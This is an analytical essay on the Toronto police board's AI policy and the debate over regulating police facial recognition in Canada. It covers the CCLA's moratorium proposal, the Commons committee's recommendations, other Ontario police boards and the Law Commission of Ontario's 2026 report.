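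The Service's entry now lists the system's purpose, its two authorised users and its safeguards. It contains no report from the chief, no assessment and no plan to pause, so it is unclear whether the Board ever formally approved the system's continued use. The entry also doesn't indicate that the database may include people with no conviction and no outstanding charge. Kosseim thought it conceivable that tens or even hundreds of thousands of the photographs showed such people.

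The policy has partly addressed McPhail's complaint about deployment. Anyone can now look up which AI tools the Service says it uses, whereas the public learned of the NEC system more than a year after the Service bought it. But most of the documents people would need to judge the tools are missing.

### The procedure and the next facial recognition system

The Board and the Service have done more to address McPhail's complaint about policy-making. The Board consulted the public on its policy, and the Service invited comments on its draft AI procedure for a month in late 2022 and later posted six of the responses. The policy requires the Service to put the finished procedure on its website, along with a detailed risk assessment tool. The Toronto Police Services Board (2024) had a new procedure on AI technology, numbered 17-14, on its agenda for 31 May 2024. Yet the Service's AI page still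 describes the procedure as under development. The Toronto Police Service (2026) publishes a list of its procedures, as a separate Board policy requires, but the list gives only their titles and dates.

Procurement is harder to judge because the approval process has left little record. The Toronto Police Service Board (2026), as the Board now calls itself, mentioned no AI approvals in its annual report for 2025. The report is a few pages long, so the omission is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the public list, where every tool except the NEC system is rated Low Risk and therefore needed no approval.

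Replacing the NEC system should be a proper test of the process. Ricochet Media reported that the Service called for bids in December 2024 and closed the call on 14 February 2025. In 2023, the Service had asked vendors for information about a system that could handle 8,000 to 10,000 images a year, about double the current 4,000 searches. It also wanted a database of unsolved cases that the software would continuously compare with new arrest photographs. The current system does not run searches automatically.

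The Service told Ricochet that it would use the new system in the same way as the old one, "with no changes to processes or scope". The Service's chief information officer, Colin Stairs, said that the fingerprint system already had a continuous search and that an analyst would still check every lead. Even if the scope stays the same, the purchase probably still needs Board approval. The policy counts any AI product the Service has never used as new, and a continuous search is a substantial change even if NEC wins the contract again. The Service's list contains no report to the Board about a replacement and still names only the NEC system.

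Anyone could download the call for bids for this purchase from a contracting website. But Ricochet had to use freedom of information law to get the 2023 request to vendors and some of their responses, and Stairs declined to name the companies that had answered the later call. The AI policy does not change how the Service handles access requests. It could make them less necessary, but only if the Service posts the chief's reports online.

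### What the Service knows about its own tools

All of this disclosure depends on the Service knowing which AI tools its members use. In May 2026, the city's auditor general reported in *Audit of the Toronto Police Service's Information Technology Governance* (Anderson, 2026) that the Service had few technical controls against unauthorised AI tools and did not actively monitor members' access to them. Mandatory training on responsible use was still in development, more than four years after the Board had called for every member to learn to recognise new AI. An officer could therefore repeat the Clearview episode with another free tool, and the chief might again find out only afterwards.

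The audit also covered privacy assessments. For five systems that held personal data, Anderson found no documents showing that the Service had dealt with every finding before launch. The Service replied that it either fixes the risks these assessments identify or formally accepts them before a system goes live. Anderson did not say whether any of the five systems used AI. If the same thing happened with an AI tool, the Board could have the assessment and still not know whether anyone had acted on it.

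The Service agreed in principle to explore blocking or monitoring unauthorised tools and to train all its members, subject to funding, and estimated that it would finish by the end of 2028. It added that technical controls alone could not realistically stop officers from using AI on the internet. The Board promised to review the AI policy by the end of 2027. Under the Board's own rule, a review is due at least every three years, so one completed at the end of 2027 would be late even counting from the 2024 amendment.

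## Whether a board policy is enough without legislation

If the Board misses its deadline for reviewing the AI policy, it breaks its own rule but not the law, and it can change the rule by a vote. The CCLA wanted firmer rules. In March 2022 McPhail asked the Commons committee to ban facial recognition for mass surveillance, and to halt its other uses, particularly by police, until Canada had "comprehensive and effective legislation". That legislation would have to provide a clear legal framework, rigorous accountability and transparency provisions, independent oversight and effective means of enforcement. She also asked the committee to consider whether Canada should allow the technology at all, not just when and how.

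This moratorium covered only facial recognition, not the crime forecasting and other tools that the Toronto policy also governs. *Facial Recognition Technology and the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the final report of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, records a broader proposal from Cynthia Khoo, a co-author of *To Surveil and Predict*. She wanted to halt all algorithmic policing while a national commission or judicial inquiry worked out which uses were compatible with human rights.

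The CCLA's conditions are a fair test of how much a police board can do without legislation, though McPhail is not on record as assessing the Toronto policy against them.

### The policy against the CCLA's conditions

The policy goes further than McPhail asked by banning any AI tool that results in mass surveillance, not only facial recognition. But police may disagree about what counts as mass surveillance. Gordon Sage, a director general at the RCMP, Canada's federal police, told the committee that he did not consider even the use of Clearview, with its three billion images, mass surveillance. Toronto's policy should still rule out Clearview, because it also bans tools that use illegally sourced data.

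The policy does not impose the moratorium. It classes searching mug shots with facial recognition as High Risk, so the Board may approve it. The Board could have halted the technology in its own force by putting it in the Extreme tier until Ontario or Parliament legislated, but it chose to judge each tool separately. Pausing the NEC system would have amounted to a short local moratorium, but there is no public sign that it was paused.

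A clear legal framework is the condition a police board is least able to meet. The Board can instruct the chief, but it cannot give the police a legal power they lack. Colin Stairs, the Service's chief information officer, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that the Service operates under the Identification of Criminals Act and so searches only mug shots, which come from arrests. The authority to take someone's photograph does not necessarily extend to running it through facial recognition for years afterwards. McPhail told the committee that gaps in the law had allowed some uses of the technology that no judge had yet examined. Kosseim, the provincial privacy commissioner, said that courts might not rule on facial recognition under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms for several years, and that police could not assume they had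 lawful authority. In Toronto, the chief's interpretation of that authority stands unless the Board or a court rejects it.

As written, the policy is strongest on accountability and transparency. The chief's public reports and the list of tools would give residents much of what McPhail wanted if the Service published all the documents.

Independent oversight is more doubtful. The Board is separate from the Service but responsible for it, and when the Board reviews a High Risk tool after deployment, it is reviewing its own decision to approve the tool. The privacy commissioner is more independent but can only advise. When Commissioner Kosseim disputed four of the Service's Low risk ratings in 2024, the Service kept them.

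Enforcement is weaker still, because the policy sets no penalties. The Board can withhold approval or order the chief to stop using a tool, but a resident harmed by an unapproved tool would probably have to seek a remedy under another law. The Clearview affair also gives no reason to expect police forces to punish their own members, since the RCMP confirmed to the committee that it had reprimanded no officer over the software. Lorinc thought nobody should assume that the chief would enforce the new policy, given how police had recently handled such technologies.

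### Whether a moratorium would work

Ya'ara Saks, a Liberal member of the committee, asked McPhail how a moratorium could be effective when the technology was already so widespread. McPhail replied that people may disobey any law, as the pandemic had made everyone aware. She said a moratorium might not be completely effective, but "the stakes are so high" that Canada should still try. She added that one purpose of a pause would be to let the government fix a major gap in privacy law, which gave the federal commissioner no power to issue binding orders.

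This rebuts the claim that an imperfect moratorium is worthless, but it leaves open how to enforce one. Toronto's experience partly supports McPhail. Few officers went back to Clearview after the chief ordered them to stop, and even fewer probably would have if everyone had known about the order.

Other witnesses objected to the moratorium itself. Stairs thought police had to balance public safety against human rights, and said the Toronto service used facial recognition only in major cases. Owen Larter of Microsoft said the effort would be better put into regulation. His company had stopped selling facial recognition to police in the United States but not in Canada, on the grounds that Canada had a federal privacy framework. Most witnesses, however, considered that framework insufficient.

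Daniel Therrien, then the federal privacy commissioner, made the best case against a complete halt. He wanted legislation to permit a narrow set of uses, such as investigating serious crimes or finding missing children, and to prohibit others. He called this a partial moratorium. A complete halt could also block investigations like one the RCMP cited, in which, according to Sage, facial recognition had identified and located a sexually exploited child after traditional methods had failed for nine or ten years.

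Therrien and McPhail wanted similar laws, and both expected the law to permit some beneficial uses. They differed mainly on what the police should do in the meantime. A moratorium that began in 2022 and lasted until comprehensive legislation passed would still be in force, and police would have gone more than four years without a tool that sometimes helps victims. But a moratorium might have brought the legislation sooner, because police forces that had to wait for a law before using facial recognition would have lobbied hard for one. Forces that can already use it have little reason to press for a law that restricts it.

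### How cautious Canadian police had been

McPhail weakened the case for urgency when she told the committee that she knew of no innocent person in Canada harmed by a false match. She partly credited police forces that had been "cautious and measured". In the United States, where police had moved faster, the American Civil Liberties Union was suing in several states on behalf of misidentified men, all of them Black. Police had handcuffed one of the men, Robert Williams, and dragged him from his home in front of his children.

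The committee's report later paraphrased her as saying she knew of no Canadian case in which a misidentification had led to criminal charges. Her own statement was broader, since a false match can do harm without leading to a charge.

"Cautious" was also a generous description, given how Toronto police had used Clearview. The federal privacy commissioner found that the RCMP could not account for about 85% of its Clearview searches. Sage said these searches were tests, and that officers had tried the software on pictures of celebrities and themselves.

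RCMP officials had told the committee that Clearview was the only facial recognition the force had used. In July 2022, four months after McPhail testified, the RCMP wrote to correct this. It was also using two tools, Spotlight and Traffic Jam, which search open websites with facial recognition and other methods to help identify victims of trafficking and sexual exploitation. After the Clearview affair, the RCMP had set up a program to review new technologies, but it had not yet reviewed either tool. The tools served a good purpose, but a force that does not recognise when it is using facial recognition cannot be relied on to regulate that use.

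Police can also become less cautious. The Toronto service has since sought a system that could handle about twice as many searches. In England and Wales, where local forces have also been free to choose their own AI tools, police scanned more than 4.6 million faces with live facial recognition in 2024, according to CBA National Magazine's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026). The Toronto policy offers some protection, since a substantial expansion should need the Board's approval.

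### The policy's defenders and critics

Dubi Kanengisser, the Board official who led the drafting, defended the policy before the committee. He pointed out that the Service must justify a High Risk tool, and said the Board would not accept, for example, indiscriminate tracking, demonstrably inaccurate technology, or an arrest based on a software match that no human had confirmed. Stairs added that part of the problem had been "insufficient visibility and guidance to frontline officers", which fairly describes how Clearview spread.

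Teresa Scassa, a privacy law expert at the University of Ottawa, told Lorinc that the policy looked like "a very genuine effort" to deal with the issues. She was most struck that the Board had written one at all. The Board could have waited for the province, which still has not acted. Scassa praised the Board for acting without legislation, but she did not argue that legislation was unnecessary. She blamed the division of powers between the federal government and the provinces for Canada's failure to develop a coherent framework.

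The Board could fix some of the problems critics raise itself. It could partly address Kate Robertson's complaint that the Service need not seek independent verification by making verification a condition of every purchase. Getting vendors to cooperate would be harder. Alex LaPlante, who worked on AI at the Royal Bank of Canada's research lab, told the committee that outsiders could not validate or audit many facial recognition products. She said false positive rates for women and racialised people could be ten or even a hundred times higher with some algorithms. A police board can refuse to buy a product that nobody may test, but a statute could require testing of every product sold to Canadian police.

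The Board could also have included whistleblower protection in the policy. Ontario's privacy commissioner had recommended a secure and anonymous way for members of the Service to report breaches, such as colleagues sharing an app that nobody had assessed, but the approved policy does not provide one. Scassa pointed out that whistleblower laws elsewhere in Canada have not been especially effective. The omission still matters in Toronto because the Board relies on the chief for information, and the chief was slow to learn about Clearview.

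Anna Artyushina welcomed the policy's risk-based approach and its promise of open procurement, but her complaint that it does not address why police need such tools is more fundamental. Kristen Thomasen, a law professor who had co-written the submission from LEAF and the Citizen Lab researchers, told the committee that the policy still treated algorithmic policing as inevitable and as a net benefit whose risks the police could reduce.

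McPhail made a similar point when she asked the committee to study whether to use facial recognition. The Toronto process can consider need, but only for one tool at a time and after the police have decided they want it, so it is poorly suited to deciding whether police should have a whole class of technology. The Board can still make such a decision, as it did when it ruled out predicting who will offend, regardless of how useful a particular product might be.

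### What the Commons committee recommended

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics reported in October 2022, after holding nine public meetings and hearing 33 witnesses. The report's summary described its main proposal as a moratorium on facial recognition in Canada, but the recommendation itself was much narrower. It applied to federal police and Canadian industries, so it would not have restricted the Toronto police. It also exempted uses that had a judge's authorisation or that followed "confirmed consultation" with the federal privacy commissioner. Even the RCMP could therefore have consulted the commissioner, heard objections and gone ahead.

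The committee's other recommendations were closer to the CCLA's conditions. It called for legislation to define acceptable uses of facial recognition and other algorithmic tools and to prohibit all other uses, including mass surveillance. It also wanted clear penalties for violations by police, and oversight that included powers to audit and to make orders. Federal institutions would have to disclose their acquisitions, including free trials, subject to national security. The committee also proposed a public registry of algorithmic tools used by "any entity operating in Canada", which would presumably include even small businesses that use chatbots. Toronto's list is much easier to maintain because it covers only police tools.

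The government introduced a privacy and AI bill, C-27, in June 2022, while the committee was still at work. The bill would have let the federal privacy commissioner make binding orders against companies, but the committee noted that the obligations in the bill's AI part would not apply to government institutions, so it would have done little about police use of AI even if it had passed. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

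### Other police boards

Police boards have continued to adopt AI policies without a statute. Durham's board approved one in 2024, York's in February 2026, and London, Ontario's in April 2026. A central test in London's policy, quoted by Global News, is that AI must further law enforcement "in a manner that outweighs identified risks". Toronto's guiding principles similarly require the benefit to law enforcement to outweigh the risks.

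London's board will receive a report on AI compliance and risk every year, while in Toronto the chief's required reports on a High Risk tool end 27 months after full deployment. London's board should therefore hear about old tools for longer. The public in London may learn less, however, because staff expected to need a separate public summary in case parts of the annual report were sensitive. Toronto requires the chief's reports to be published online with only the confidential material removed.

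The Peel Police Service Board, west of Toronto, held three public consultations on police AI in the fall of 2025 and published a report on what residents, community organisations and experts told it.

Local policies let boards learn from one another and improve on Toronto's text. But a resident's protection then depends on which force is investigating, and no municipal board governs the RCMP or the Ontario Provincial Police, both of which used Clearview. Board policies also set separate rules for each force, whereas McPhail had asked for one law covering the public and private sectors, because both were using the same technologies under different rules.

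### The law in late 2026

No comprehensive statute governs police use of AI in Ontario or in Canada as a whole, though police are still subject to the Charter, the common law and privacy legislation. In May 2022, the federal, provincial and territorial privacy commissioners issued joint guidance on police use of facial recognition that explains existing law and recommends good practice, but they also wanted legislation.

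Ontario's 2024 law on AI in the public sector could have closed the gap, but it left out police and courts. The Law Commission of Ontario, a law reform body, had wanted the bill to cover police services, courts and tribunals, according to Law360's *Ontario AI legislation is in need of significant amendment, law commission says*. The commission's counsel Ryan Fritsch called the omission "a huge hole in the legislation" in Law360 Canada's *Law Commission of Ontario seeking answers on use of AI in criminal justice*.

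The Law Commission of Ontario then spent more than a year on the subject, heard from over 1,400 people and published its final report, *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), on 22 October. The report's 29 recommendations include a provincial statute on AI in criminal justice, according to the commission's *Project Overview*. The commission also wants a public registry, standardised risk assessments, rules for AI evidence in court and a dedicated supervisory body. Until that body exists, the commission would give more oversight duties to institutions such as Ontario's Inspector General of Policing.

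McPhail, Pratt and Singh (2025) wrote the project's issue paper on systemic oversight after McPhail left the CCLA. Two CCLA directors sat on the project's advisory committee, as did the Toronto police's chief information security officer. One of the directors, Tamir Israel, now leads the CCLA's work on privacy, surveillance and technology. In 2022, as a lawyer at a public interest technology law clinic, he asked the Commons committee for a permanent ban on automated live biometric recognition by police in public spaces, and for Criminal Code amendments limiting police facial recognition to serious crimes. Neither his seat on the advisory committee nor McPhail's paper shows that the CCLA endorses the commission's recommendations.

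The commission calls its proposed statute a "baseline" for AI in criminal justice. If that means a minimum, Toronto could keep its stricter rules, such as the ban on predicting who will offend, and the province could supply the independent supervisor that the Board cannot create. For now these are only recommendations, and Ontario police services still largely decide for themselves which AI tools to use.
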